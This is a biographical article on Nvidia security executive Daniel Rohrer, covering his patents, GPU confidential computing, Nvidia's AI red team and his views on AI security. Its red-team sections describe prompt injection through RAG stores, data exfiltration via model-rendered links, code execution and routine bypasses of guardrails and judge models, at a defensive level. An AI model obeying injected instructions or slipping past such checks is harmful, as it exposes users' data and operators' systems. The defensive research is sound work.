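# Daniel Rohrer: career at Nvidia and work on AI security

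## Education, career at Nvidia and present post

Daniel Rohrer is vice president of software product security, architecture and research at Nvidia, the American company that designs graphics processors and many of the chips used for artificial intelligence. He joined as an intern around the end of the 1990s, worked on graphics software, and moved into management and later into security.

Product security protects what a company ships to its customers, rather than its own offices and networks. At Nvidia, that means chips, the low-level software inside them, drivers, programming tools and AI models. Nvidia's current profile, *Daniel Rohrer*, describes his work on platform security, confidential computing (hardware protection of data and code during processing) and the security of AI models and agents. He also sits on Nvidia's AI ethics review committee, and in 2024 he won a seat on the board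 of OASIS Open, an international standards consortium.

Most public information about Rohrer's career comes from short official biographies. Nvidia wrote some of them. Others appeared with conference listings and board announcements, in wording so similar that Nvidia or Rohrer probably supplied it. The biographies agree on the outline of his career but differ on some details.

### Education and first roles

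Rohrer holds a master's degree from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Nvidia's current profile gives the subject as computer science, while an older biography on the company's blog gives it as computer graphics. Both may describe the same degree, since graphics is a branch of computer science, but Nvidia has not explained the change. His official biographies list no undergraduate degree and no job before Nvidia.

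The date of his internship is uncertain by a year or two because none of the sources cited here gives a starting year. OASIS Open's June 2024 announcement of his election, *OASIS Membership Elects New Leaders to its Board of Directors*, lists a 24-year tenure, which implies a start in 1999 or 2000. *Daniel Rohrer*, a speaker page for Google Cloud's spring 2026 conference, lists 27 years, which implies 1998 or 1999. Nvidia's current profile places the internship "more than 27 years ago". The stated tenure rose by three years in a little under two. Perhaps someone reused an old figure in 2024, or counted from his first permanent job instead of the internship.

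Nvidia's older biography of Rohrer has the fullest list of his next roles. He worked on 3D software, then managed 3D and kernel development, then created what the company calls its GPU software chip development organisation. This order is likely but not certain, because the biography presents these as a range of roles and gives no dates.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with a great many small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many pieces of data at once. Engineers designed it to draw three-dimensional scenes, in which every point on the screen needs similar sums, and the same design later proved well suited to neural networks. Programs do not command the chip directly. They pass requests to a driver, which is software that translates them into instructions for a particular GPU and manages the chip's memory. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, the core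 of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware on behalf of every other program. (In GPU programming "kernel" can also mean a small program that runs on the GPU itself. Nvidia does not specify which it means here, though the operating-system sense fits better with a career in driver-level software.)

This work bears on security because the kernel limits what an ordinary application can touch, even after an attacker hijacks it, but does not limit code inside the kernel in the same way. One error in a kernel-mode driver can therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine. A GPU can also copy data to and from the computer's main memory without the central processor handling each transfer, so an attacker who controls the driver or the GPU's internal software may be able to read other programs' data there. A manager of 3D and kernel development would have had to know these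 boundaries in detail, whether or not anyone called it security work at the time.

Nvidia does not explain what the chip development organisation did. Its name suggests that it prepared software for new GPUs before and after the first chips came back from the factory.

The date of his promotion to vice president is not public either. He was already vice president of software product security when the older biography appeared. That biography dates from the early 2020s, since it was written "over 22 years" after his internship. By June 2024 his title also included architecture and research. The word "software" appears in some versions of the title but not others, even within the OASIS Open announcement, and the difference is probably unimportant.

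### Patents

Patents offer evidence independent of the biographies, but lists of them need checking. Patent Leaderboard's *Daniel Rohrer*, a page from a commercial ranking of US inventors, lists five patents under that name, four of them Nvidia's, and places the inventor in Basel. The one that isn't Nvidia's is almost certainly "Back-pressure safeguard", from 2016, which has a co-inventor who appears on none of the others. The site has probably merged two people.

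The earliest of the five is US patent 7474312, *Memory redirect primitive for a secure graphics processing unit*, from January 2009. The patent database Patsnap reproduces parts of its text. The inventors observe that an intruder can copy protected films or pictures out of a GPU's memory, or put a fake image on the screen to trick a user into typing a password. Encrypting everything would help, but it takes a lot of computation and slows the picture down.

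Their alternative is a check on each access to memory. An authentication module at the front of the GPU establishes who the user is. At the back, next to the memory, a security engine holds a table that matches ranges of memory addresses and user identities to privileges. Each read or write request reaches the engine with the user's authenticated identity attached, and there are then three possible outcomes:

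- If the address is not in the table, the request needs no special privilege and goes ahead.
- If the address is in the table and the user has the right privilege, the request also goes ahead.
- If the address is in the table and the user lacks the privilege, the engine redirects the request, so that it never reaches the protected location.

The scheme uses a table lookup, which takes far less computation than encrypting data. It protects only the ranges listed in the table, so all others are open by default. It also depends on whoever programs the table, because anyone who can rewrite the entries can remove the protection.

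The Daniel Rohrer named on the 2009 patent, number 7474312, is probably the same man. Patent Leaderboard lists Paolo E. Sabella as co-inventor, and also lists Sabella on a December 2008 patent with Jonah M. Alben, a senior Nvidia engineer. This connection and the patent's subject make it very probably an Nvidia patent. The inventor's addresses on later Nvidia patents also fit one career. *System and Method for Mitigating Shock Failure in an Electronic Device* (2015), which is unrelated to computer security, names Rohrer as sole inventor, with an address in Santa Clara, where Nvidia has its headquarters. By 2023 the Daniel Rohrer on an Nvidia patent lived in Cary, North Carolina, a short drive from Chapel Hill. Nvidia may have employed two inventors called Daniel Rohrer, but that is unlikely. If the 2009 patent is his, he was working on the security of GPU memory more than a decade before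 the first biography that gives him a security title. The patent does not show that security was his main job then, or that Nvidia ever built the device.

The 2023 patent is firmer evidence, because it is plainly about security and its dates are on record. Rohrer and three co-inventors filed Nvidia's *Application firewalls based on self-modeling service flows* in January 2020. A conventional web application firewall blocks requests that match hand-written rules for known attacks, and it can miss anything unusual. The inventors propose instead to train a model on a service's own logs, which pair each past request with the status code the server returned, such as one beginning with 2 for success or 5 for a server error. When a new request arrives, the firewall converts it into numbers, and the model predicts the server's response. If the confidence score falls below a set threshold, the firewall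 blocks the request before the server processes it.

This should catch malformed input that would crash a service, including kinds that no rule-writer has foreseen. It looks weaker against malicious requests that the server handles normally, such as a data theft that returns a success code, because those requests would be labelled as good in the training data. The filing shows that Rohrer was working on security, and on using machine learning for it, by the start of 2020.

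The most recent patent, from October 2025, concerns privacy-preserving authentication among several parties. One of its co-inventors, Christopher Schneider, also worked on the firewall.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

The largest technical project in Rohrer's biographies is confidential computing on GPUs, which OASIS Open and Google Cloud both say he "led efforts" to deliver.

Companies have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to work on data in readable form. A hospital that rents a cloud server to run a model on patient records must therefore trust the cloud operator, its staff and its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. Confidential computing aims to remove that need for trust. It goes well beyond the table in the 2009 patent because it must protect data even from the people who run the machine. On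 Nvidia's GPUs, it combines isolation, encryption and attestation.

To isolate the customer's program, the central processor runs it in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key kept in one of the processor's own registers. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a slide deck on the Hopper generation of GPUs, the GPU places most of its memory in a protected region behind hardware firewalls. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an analysis from IBM Research and Ohio State University, found that in confidential computing mode the GPU also hides 99.78% of its control registers, which outside software could otherwise use to control the chip.

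Encryption protects data travelling between the two chips, since an attacker with access to the machine might observe the connection. At the start of a session, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys, of which Gu and colleagues counted 44. The driver then encrypts the customer's data and places it in a staging area in ordinary shared memory. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it and processes it inside the protected region. Results return by the same route, also encrypted.

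Attestation lets the customer check that all this is happening before sending anything secret. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the confidential-computing vendor Edgeless Systems, Nvidia burns a unique private key into every H100, the first GPU to support the technology, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it checks and measures its internal software. It can then sign a report of those measurements with a key that traces back to the certificate. The customer's software verifies the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values and releases the data only if they match. The customer no longer has to trust the cloud operator, but still has to trust Nvidia, which makes the chip, issues the certificate and writes the software being measured.

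A background in drivers is relevant here because, to make the H100 work in this way, Nvidia had to write new secure firmware, add confidential paths to the driver for its CUDA programming platform, and set up the process for verifying attestations. Nvidia opened a private preview in July 2023 and later made the feature generally available for virtual machines with a single GPU.

Outside researchers have since tested the system's security. Nvidia documents parts of the design only thinly, so for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu and colleagues had to audit the company's software and insert their own code to see what it did. They call the system a major step forward, but they found that it protects the bulk of the data better than the information around it. In one of the six data paths they examined, the driver encrypts the content of its messages to the GPU but leaves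 the message queue's own records readable. The researchers could find those records in a large memory by searching for a table whose first entry is its own address. Timing and some signals between the chips also remain visible. An observer would not get the patient records this way but might learn something about what the machine is doing and when.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Rohrer's own work. The biographies credit him with leading efforts to deliver the technology, a management role, but do not call him its inventor. The company's technical account, Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues' *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* (2023), lists seven Nvidia authors but not Rohrer, and none of the patents under his name appears to cover the design. An executive can contribute a great deal to such a project by securing staff, money and space on the chip, but no independent account describes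 what he did.

### Place in Nvidia's security leadership

Nvidia's most senior security executive is David Reber, not Rohrer. CXOTalk's *David Reber, NVIDIA* introduces Reber as chief security officer and head of product security. Before joining Nvidia, he spent more than a decade as a senior staff officer in the US intelligence community and then directed security for cloud services at the software company Nutanix. Nvidia still listed him as chief security officer among the speakers at its main 2026 conference, in *Hear From Industry Visionaries That Were at GTC 2026*.

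Reber's and Rohrer's titles both include product security. Reber appears to be responsible for security as a whole, with Rohrer under him running the architecture and research side of product security, though Rohrer's biographies do not identify his manager. *Darrell Hunt*, a third-party profile on The Org, lists Hunt as senior director of product security, in charge of teams for software security architecture, tools, incident response and training. Hunt may well work for Rohrer, since his title is more junior and his remit includes architecture, but the profile does not identify his manager either.

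On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced changes to the leadership of its compliance and security organisation, as part of a programme to stop the smuggling and diversion of its chips. It created the post of chief compliance officer, which reports to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board. It also announced a new vice president for global intelligence and national security, and said that its chief security officer "will report directly to the CEO". A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), mainly covers the compliance post and mentions that congressional hearings were approaching.

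Reber had held the title of chief security officer since at least the spring, although Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, counted the post among three new ones. Nvidia itself had listed all three under a heading about new leadership roles. The reporting line appears to be new. If Reber remains in the post, he now reports directly to Huang, which may give product security a shorter route to the chief executive. Rohrer holds none of the three posts, and their stated purpose is mostly export control and national security, so there is no sign that his job has changed.

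## The Nvidia AI red team and Rohrer's connection to it

An AI red team attacks its own organisation's AI systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Nvidia has had one since at least June 2023, when Will Pearce and Joseph Lucas described it on the company's technical blog in *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*. Rohrer's post covers much of the same ground, which suggests he may well oversee the team, but none of the sources cited here names its manager.

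### Members and management

Pearce and Lucas described the team as a mix of data scientists and offensive security professionals, whose job is to break into systems. Pearce had come from Microsoft, where he led a red team for machine learning on the Azure cloud, according to Nvidia's *Will Pearce*. By August 2024 he was running Dreadnode, a security company he had co-founded. Rich Harang, a statistician, joined Nvidia as a security architect in August 2022, according to his CV, *Richard E. Harang, Ph.D.* He presented the team's work at Black Hat, a large security conference, in 2024 and 2025.

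The best evidence of a link to Rohrer is a slide from the first of those talks, *Practical LLM Security* (2024). Harang listed twelve people under the heading "NVIDIA AI Red Team / Product Security AI folks" and added "One team". Product security was Rohrer's area, and Harang described his own work as belonging to both groups. If the two groups formed a single unit, Rohrer probably managed at least some of its members. But "One team" may mean only that they worked closely together.

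Rohrer's name is not on that slide or on the list of ten red team members that Lynch and Harang (2025) showed a year later in *From Prompts to Pwns*. Eight of those ten were also on the earlier slide. Rohrer's absence means little, because both slides seem to list the people who do the testing.

Some evidence suggests that the team may have reported to someone other than Rohrer. Pearce and Lucas placed it "under the banner of information security", which in many companies is a separate department from product security. David Reber was already Nvidia's chief security officer when he gave the interview *Cybersecurity Strategy and AI in 2023*, so the team could have reported to him without going through Rohrer. Leon Derczynski, who appears on both slides, runs his main project with the group behind NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia product, according to Nvidia's *Leon Derczynski*.

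Rohrer has come close to claiming the red team's work without naming the team. In an interview with Mike Vizard for the technology site Techstrong.ai, he said that to narrow the gap between security staff and data scientists, "We did some training at Black Hat this year". He added that he and his team were investing in ways to pass on 30 years of security experience in three to six months. In his 2024 candidate statement for the OASIS board, he described himself as active in AI security "through training, open source tooling and other initiatives". The red team has publicly provided both training and open source tools. But "we" can mean Nvidia as a whole, and his official biographies mention his work on AI security but not a red team.

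Nvidia's report on the 2024 conferences, *NVIDIA Presents AI Security Expertise at Leading Cybersecurity Conferences*, mentions Rohrer only as a speaker on AI data centres, in a session that the security company Trend Micro hosted. He probably had some management responsibility for the red team's work, but there is no evidence that he carried out an assessment or taught a course.

### How the team assesses a system

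Pearce and Lucas define a machine-learning system as including the model, the server that runs it, the store of training data and any program that acts on the model's output. They divide its life into eight phases: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end of life. Each phase depends on the one before, so an attacker who gets into one can often reach others.

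The boundaries between phases are natural places for controls. For example, researchers often save models in a Python file format called pickle, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Banning pickle outright would slow research, so Pearce and Lucas suggest allowing it in development but requiring staff to convert models to a safer format before production.

An assessment covers four kinds of work:

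- **Reconnaissance:** finding out which systems exist and how they connect.
- **Technical vulnerabilities:** looking for ordinary software flaws, such as a development server that asks for no password.
- **Model vulnerabilities:** testing for weaknesses peculiar to machine learning, such as data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves.
- **Harm and abuse:** checking whether people could misuse the model, whether it is biased, and whether it suits the setting where it will run.

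The team then relates its findings to technical, reputational and compliance risk. A single flaw can create all three, since a break-in may embarrass the company and require it to notify regulators.

Nvidia prefers to keep the skills on the same or neighbouring teams rather than in separate departments. This helps with problems such as prompt injection, in which text given to a language model makes it follow an attacker's instructions. If an application runs program code that the model writes, an injected instruction can become a command on the company's server. A data scientist might notice the model's odd behaviour but miss the unsafe handling of code, and a conventional tester might do the reverse.

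Pearce and Lucas also propose using the framework for rehearsals. In one scenario, a company has left a storage area holding its production models open to the public, and somebody has changed the files. Participants have to work out whether a technical flaw was the cause, which phases of development it affects, who is responsible for the models, and whether those people would have noticed the change.

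### Training courses and garak

The team taught a two-day course at Black Hat in August 2023 and described it that October in *Machine Learning Security Training*. The course had 200 slides and more than 20 notebooks, documents that mix explanation with code students can run. It began with basic numerical programming, moved on to several older kinds of attack on machine learning, and ended with attacks on large language models. In evasion, one of the older kinds, an attacker crafts an input that the model will misclassify. Extraction reconstructs a model from its answers, inversion recovers its training data, and membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in that data.

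Harang taught the course again at Black Hat's European conference that December. Nvidia and Dreadnode ran the 2024 version together, and Nvidia's *Discover How AI Is Revolutionizing Cybersecurity at Black Hat and DEF CON* lists Harang, Pearce and the Nvidia researcher Erick Galinkin as the teachers. They taught it twice in four days. Nvidia also offers a self-paced version online. The company found that most of the 2023 students were only beginning to secure machine learning, but it has not reported how much they learned.

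Derczynski leads the development of garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), a free program that automates part of red teaming. A generator connects garak to the model or application under test. Probes send prompts designed to cause a particular failure, and detectors check each reply for that failure. The user gets a failure rate for each probe and a log of the attempts that succeeded.

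Garak had just under 120 probes in August 2024. By December 2026 the current version, 0.18.0, had more than 190, according to Nvidia's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, and it can now test agents (models that use tools and take actions) and models that accept images or sound. Derczynski hosted the code under his own account on the code-sharing site GitHub before it moved to Nvidia's. The copyright notice still carries his name, and the 2024 paper on garak lists him, Galinkin and three others as authors, but not Rohrer. If Rohrer had a part in garak, he probably supported the work, as his OASIS statement suggests.

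### What the team has found

Harang's 2024 talk drew on a year of testing, mostly of applications that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using documents fetched from a data store. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no built-in way to separate them, so anyone who can get a document into the store can influence the answers. Harang's main advice was to treat a model's output as if an attacker had written it, and to design the rest of the application accordingly.

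Some of his examples involved no attacker. Employees often set the wrong permissions on files, and nobody notices while the files are hard to find. A RAG system searches well enough to find them. Logs can also expose private information. If a manager asks a model to summarise private notes on job candidates, the log may keep long extracts, which staff without access to the notes may be able to read.

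Harang was also sceptical of guardrails, the filters and rules that restrict a model's inputs and outputs. He considered them useful for keeping ordinary users on topic but generally weaker as security. A filter that blocks every mention of a secret project can confirm the project's name, because the model refuses to discuss the real name but answers normally about invented ones. He thought the reliable way to stop a model leaking data was to withhold the data from it.

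In October 2025 Lucas, Derczynski, Daniel Teixeira and colleagues published *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, based on assessments of dozens of applications. They named three main weaknesses.

| Weakness | Possible result | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The application runs code that the model wrote | An attacker takes control of the application's server | Let the model choose only from a fixed set of safe functions, or run its code in an isolated sandbox |
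| Loose permissions on a RAG data store | Users read documents they should not see, or outsiders plant instructions | Check each user's access rights, and let users exclude outside material |
| The application displays links and images from the model's output | A link or image request carries private data to an attacker's server | Load images only from approved sites, and show a link's full address before opening it |

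Some of these remedies take little effort, such as a list of approved image sites. Limiting who can add to a data store is harder, because an assistant that summarises email has to read messages from strangers. The team suggests letting users exclude external mail or search it separately.

Harang had already covered all three weaknesses in his talk 14 months earlier. The third had been publicly known since mid-2023, and the team was still finding it. These are mostly faults in how developers build applications around a model, so a better model would not necessarily remove them.

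The team has since turned mainly to agents, which are riskier because a misled agent can act as well as answer. After six months of assessing them, it published *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* in July 2026. The team repeatedly found missing access controls, tools that could run any code, unrestricted outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys stored as plain text. Testers also routinely got past guardrails written as instructions to the model and a second model acting as judge.

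Nvidia has not said how many of the applications had each weakness. The findings are good evidence that these weaknesses occur in real systems, but cannot show how common they are or whether they are becoming rarer.

### What red teaming can prove

*Defining LLM Red Teaming* (2025), a paper by Nvidia researchers, explains that a low score on a public benchmark of attack prompts reveals a weakness, but passing "can never indicate security". No set of tests covers every attack, because people can rephrase text without limit and keep inventing new methods. A developer can also train a model to resist the benchmark's prompts while leaving it open to others.

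Testing is also difficult because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a prompt causes a failure with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. If a prompt causes a failure once in a hundred tries, five replies will reveal it only about 5% of the time. A tester would need about 300 replies for a 95% chance, and a patient attacker can make that many attempts. These figures apply only to prompts the tester already has.

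Human testers can go beyond the stored prompts. When a model seems close to failing, they vary the request and try again, and garak can later reuse what they find. Their results are harder to repeat or compare than a benchmark score, which is why Nvidia uses both manual and automated testing.

Nvidia's 2025 definition also distinguishes security red teaming, which looks for breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability, from content red teaming, which looks for offensive, biased or dangerous output. Pearce and Lucas had combined both in one assessment in 2023, but Harang left ethics and fairness out of his 2024 talk and argued that persuading a model to break its own rules is not usually a security problem in itself. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a claim that it has passed red teaming is incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

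Nvidia says human red teaming is a critical part of its decisions on whether to release a model, and that it postpones a release when the model falls short. It does not name any model it has held back, so outsiders cannot judge how often the testers' findings delay a release.

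## Views on AI security, talks and standards work

Most of Rohrer's recorded views on AI security come from a panel at the April 2023 RSA Conference, a large security event in San Francisco, and his interview with Mike Vizard. He argues that companies already know most of what they need to secure AI, because a model is one component of a larger computer system. He thinks they should pay more attention to the data and software around the model.

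Vizard's interview is undated. Rohrer mentions a panel at RSA, apparently in 2023, and training at Black Hat "this year". Nvidia staff taught at Black Hat in both 2023 and 2024, so the interview could be from either year, though the second half of 2023 seems more likely. His examples are mostly chatbots and phishing filters, and some of his views may have changed since agents became common.

Nvidia's profile of Rohrer also lists two technical blog posts under his name. *Edge Computing* is a guide to securing computers outside data centres, and *RAG 101* answers common questions about retrieval-augmented generation. Posts on that blog often have several authors, so the wording may not be his, but both posts fit closely with what he said in person.

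### Familiar practice and new attacks

Rohrer told Vizard that companies were racing to release AI products and sometimes skipped steps that security staff had learned over 20 or 30 years. He said a company that runs only one copy of a model should not let millions of people send it requests at once, and should establish who each user is (authentication) and what that user may do (authorisation). He described data poisoning, prompt injection and back doors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) as new kinds of attack.

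Later in the interview he likened prompt injection to older attacks on phishing filters. He said these filters have long been models of one sort or another, and attackers have long tried to trick them into letting bad emails through. He doubted that AI had changed this contest much, beyond giving both sides new tools.

The comparison captures the attacker's aim and sets a realistic expectation, since companies have reduced phishing but never eliminated it. It is less accurate about the consequences. A phishing message that gets past a filter still has to fool a person, whereas a model connected to other software can act on a malicious instruction without anyone stepping in. The standard defense against older injection attacks on databases, which is to send the command and the user's text separately, also doesn't carry over to language models.

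*Edge Computing* illustrates how familiar practice can also fail when the setting changes. A data centre relies first on controlled access to its building. A supermarket's server may be in the manager's office or an unlocked cupboard, where an intruder could steal it, copy its data or alter its operating system. Nvidia therefore advises companies to encrypt the stored data and make it hard to rewrite the part of the disk that starts the machine. The machine should also load only firmware and kernel software with a trusted signature.

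The same post rejects the old assumption that anyone already inside a network is trustworthy. A company should grant each person only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. It might let one employee view alerts without changing anything, and let another install AI applications without controlling the server. These methods are not specific to AI, and the work is to identify which old assumptions no longer hold.

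Rohrer thought that security staff and data scientists would have to work on this together, and that the first obstacle was that the two groups use the same words for different things. He also expected each group to learn from the other. Security increasingly involves searching very large amounts of data, and machine-learning teams already have the computers and habits for that.

### The system around the model

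Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a data scientist at Microsoft, moderated the RSA panel "Security as Part of Responsible AI: At Home or At Odds". Rohrer spoke alongside Vijay Bolina, the chief information security officer of Google DeepMind, and Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Bias Buccaneers. According to TechTarget's *RSAC panel warns AI poses unintended security consequences* (2023), Rohrer said people were concentrating too much on the model and too little on the system it is embedded in. He wanted tools for managing unintended consequences across that system.

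*RAG 101* applies the same idea to RAG applications. Each stage, from loading the documents to searching them, can go wrong. For instance, if the program that loads the documents skips their tables, even an excellent model will answer badly.

Some failures do begin in the model, and the panel spent much of its time on them. Chowdhury, who had worked at Twitter, warned that false statements from language models could spread as disinformation. An audience member, Ryan Kovar of the software company Splunk, described an error that no access control would have prevented. He told TechTarget that ChatGPT had mixed his work with a colleague's throughout a summary of his career.

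Rohrer could answer that the surrounding system can still limit the damage. Nvidia suggests that a RAG application link its answers to the source documents so that readers can check them. This helps when a source exists and the reader follows the link. For a general chatbot that answers without retrieving documents, the quality of the model matters much more, and Rohrer's advice is less useful.

He also told the panel that he was working with Nvidia's legal and ethics teams more than ever, and that the way security staff think about risks and harms suited those teams' problems very well. Chowdhury thought security and ethics were similar but not the same. Her example was disinformation, which some people spread deliberately and others spread because they believe it. Security methods assume an adversary, so they fit the first group better than the second. In *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2023),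 the security company Tenable drew on the session to advise security teams to find colleagues who can help with legal and ethical problems and set up regular feedback with them. Tenable did not attribute the advice to any one speaker.

### Keeping user A's data from user B

When Vizard asked whether companies also need to secure the databases that feed a model, Rohrer raised the problem of keeping requests from "user A and user B" apart. He did not work through the problem, but *RAG 101* explains most of what he left out.

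Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about staff, and its data store holds performance reviews for two employees, A and B. The store is a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. A asks the assistant what was in her last review.

1. A logs in, and the application gives her session a token that identifies her.
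2. Cheap checks run first. The application limits how many requests A can send, and a filter turns away questions that have nothing to do with the assistant's purpose.
3. The application sends A's question to the database together with her token. The database returns only passages that A has permission to read.
4. The model receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer.
5. A second filter checks the answer for offensive or irrelevant content before A sees it.

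Authorisation happens in the third step, before the model receives any private data. If A types an instruction to ignore the rules and reveal B's review, the model may well try to obey, but it has none of B's data. In a weaker design, the database returns every matching review and a written instruction tells the model to discuss only A's. The company would then depend on the model and the final filter to resist every rewording of A's request.

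Nvidia recommends role-based access control, in which permissions depend on a person's job. Because A and B may have the same job, the database also has to check A's individual permissions, which the token makes possible. Ordinary software, not the model, must attach the token. If the model writes the database query and fills in the user's name, a malicious prompt could make it fill in B's name instead. Rohrer touched on this when he told Vizard that a prompt's influence over what the system retrieves "can be a real question".

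This design does not stop every attack. An outsider might plant instructions in a document that A is allowed to read, telling the model to send her review to an outside address. The database would return both the document and the review because A has permission for both. To block the attack, the company has to restrict what the assistant can send and where.

### Layered defences

Rohrer recommended defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one failure does not expose everything. He would start by narrowing the task. A company's product assistant, for example, does not need to answer questions about holidays on Lake Como, and a model trained only on suitable material has no unsuitable material to repeat. Many companies use general models trained on much more than they need, so he advised them to add guardrails, either from Nvidia or from another company.

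The order of the filters depends partly on cost. Simple checks are quick and cheap, so they should come first, and a language model that looks for toxic content should examine only what passes them. Rohrer also asked why a company would make a 50-billion-parameter model defend itself when a much smaller one could do the job for less.

In its 2026 work on agents, Nvidia's red team routinely got past a second model acting as judge, which is discouraging because Rohrer had described a similar arrangement. The team gave no success rate, and agents give an attacker more targets than the chatbots he had in mind. The finding still matters because it comes from his own company and concerns real applications.

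Adding filters helps less than one might hope. If each of three filters misses 10% of malicious prompts, and the misses are independent, only 0.1% of those prompts get past all three. An attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The misses are also unlikely to be independent. Filters trained on similar examples tend to have similar weaknesses, so wording that gets past one may get past the others.

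Rohrer's best defence is that he never proposed relying on language filters alone. If the company limits each user to 20 requests an hour, 3,000 attempts take 150 hours, which gives its staff a fair chance of noticing. The database's permission check does not depend on how a request is worded. Layers like these fail for different reasons, so an attacker has to solve several separate problems. *RAG 101* describes guardrails as "secondary checks", which seems about right. His case for layers holds up well if a company relies mainly on authorisation and limits on the model's actions, but not if it merely stacks one filter on another.

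### Tracing faults and containing them

Vizard asked what would happen if something malicious got into a model that developers had used to make many others, and whether companies should isolate models from one another, as they divide up networks. Rohrer was not convinced they needed to go that far. He saw the problem as a supply chain attack, in which one compromised component spreads to everyone who uses it, perhaps in 300 places.

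Rohrer recommended tracking provenance by keeping a record that links each dataset to the model trained on it and to any retrained versions. When somebody finds a fault, the record shows where else to look. He compared this with a security update for OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Administrators who know which machines run the faulty version can replace it quickly.

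The comparison with software holds for finding affected models but less so for repairing them. Installing a corrected version of OpenSSH removes the flaw, but correcting a parent model does not fix the models already made from it. Further training may have weakened the fault in some of those models and left it intact in others, so each one needs testing. A provenance record also cannot reveal a fault that nobody has found. Digital signatures can show who produced a dataset and that nobody has altered it since, but the producer may have collected poisoned data.

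This is one reason Rohrer's main advice to newcomers was to look after their data. Developers do not normally copy unknown code from the web straight into a finished product, and he thought they should treat training data with the same care. That has become harder as developers use models to generate data. He gave the example of a self-driving car project that has recordings of a valley in good weather and uses AI to create versions with snow or heavy rain. A full record of that project's data would have to include the model that generated those versions.

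Repairing a model can take a long time, because retraining a very large one is expensive. Rohrer suggested that guardrails could contain the fault in the meantime, as a firewall can for a website. If taking a flawed site down for three days would lose a lot of revenue, its owner can set a web application firewall to block the specific request that triggers the flaw, and then fix the code. (His 2020 patent filing concerns a firewall of this general type.) Rohrer said "the jury's out" on how best to remove unwanted data from a model, though he expected it to be easier with small models.

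A firewall rule works best when the dangerous request has a fixed form. People can ask a model for the same private fact in countless ways, so a filter is a much less reliable stopgap here. The company has more dependable options, such as disconnecting a tool, returning to an earlier version of the model or, in a RAG application, deleting the offending document from the store. Being able to delete sensitive facts without retraining the model is a good reason to keep them in a database and out of the training data.

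Containment also requires control over the running system. A developer cannot add a filter to copies of a model that others have downloaded. It can only warn those users, and to do that it needs to know who has built on the model, which again depends on provenance.

### OASIS and the Coalition for Secure AI

Rohrer's best-documented role outside Nvidia is his seat on the board of OASIS Open. The consortium announced his election to its members on 10 June 2024 and seated him on 20 June. The notice, *2024 Board of Directors Election Results* (OASIS Open, 2024), misspells his name and lists a two-year term ending in 2025. The later press release gives 2026, which fits a two-year term.

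He is still named in OASIS Open's undated *Board of Directors* list, which includes three directors first elected in July 2025. None of the sources cited here gives the result of a 2026 election, so it is unclear whether he stayed on after his first term.

Rohrer's attendance at OASIS Open board meetings was poor at first but improved in 2025. OASIS Open's *2024 OASIS Board Attendance* (2024) lists nine meetings, five of them held on or after the day he took his seat. He attended one of the five, in August, and missed the one on his first day. No other director serving throughout that period attended so few. He attended three of the first five meetings of 2025, as did two other directors, according to OASIS Open's *2025 OASIS Board Attendance* (2025). He therefore attended four of the ten meetings in his first year. These records do not cover work that directors do between meetings.

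OASIS also hosts the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that began on 18 July 2024, a month after Rohrer joined the board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists Nvidia as a founding member, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others. CoSAI started with three areas of work: producing a catalogue of common weaknesses and a scorecard for monitoring AI systems; helping companies choose where to invest in protection; and addressing supply chain risks, including those of building on other people's models.

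The supply-chain work closely matches what Rohrer had told Vizard about provenance, and he had said that he and others at Nvidia were discussing the problem with other companies. But there is no evidence that he sits on CoSAI's governing board or wrote any of its guidance. His only documented link to CoSAI is a panel about its plans, which Nvidia listed in advance for the hacker convention DEF CON that August.

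### Conference appearances

Most of Rohrer's other known appearances were at events hosted by technology vendors. The evidence for them is usually an advance listing, which does not confirm that he attended or show what he said.

| Event | Host of the session | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RSA Conference, April 2023 | The conference | TechTarget reported his remarks |
| Black Hat, August 2024 | Trend Micro, a security vendor | Nvidia listed it in advance |
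| DEF CON, August 2024 | The convention's Red Team Village | Nvidia listed it in advance |
| RSA Conference, spring 2025 | Check Point, a security vendor | Nvidia listed it in advance |
| Google Cloud Next, spring 2026 | Google Cloud | Google Cloud gave him a speaker page but no session title |

The vendors had commercial reasons to invite him. Trend Micro was promoting a security product that runs on Nvidia software, and the talk was about using AI to protect data centres. Check Point's event was a lunch where its chief executive was to announce products, followed by a panel of executives from Check Point, Amazon Web Services, the security company Wiz and Nvidia. Google Cloud labelled Rohrer a "Partner". Such sessions can be informative, but a speaker is unlikely to criticise the host's products or his own company's.

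### Ethics roles and subjects he has not addressed

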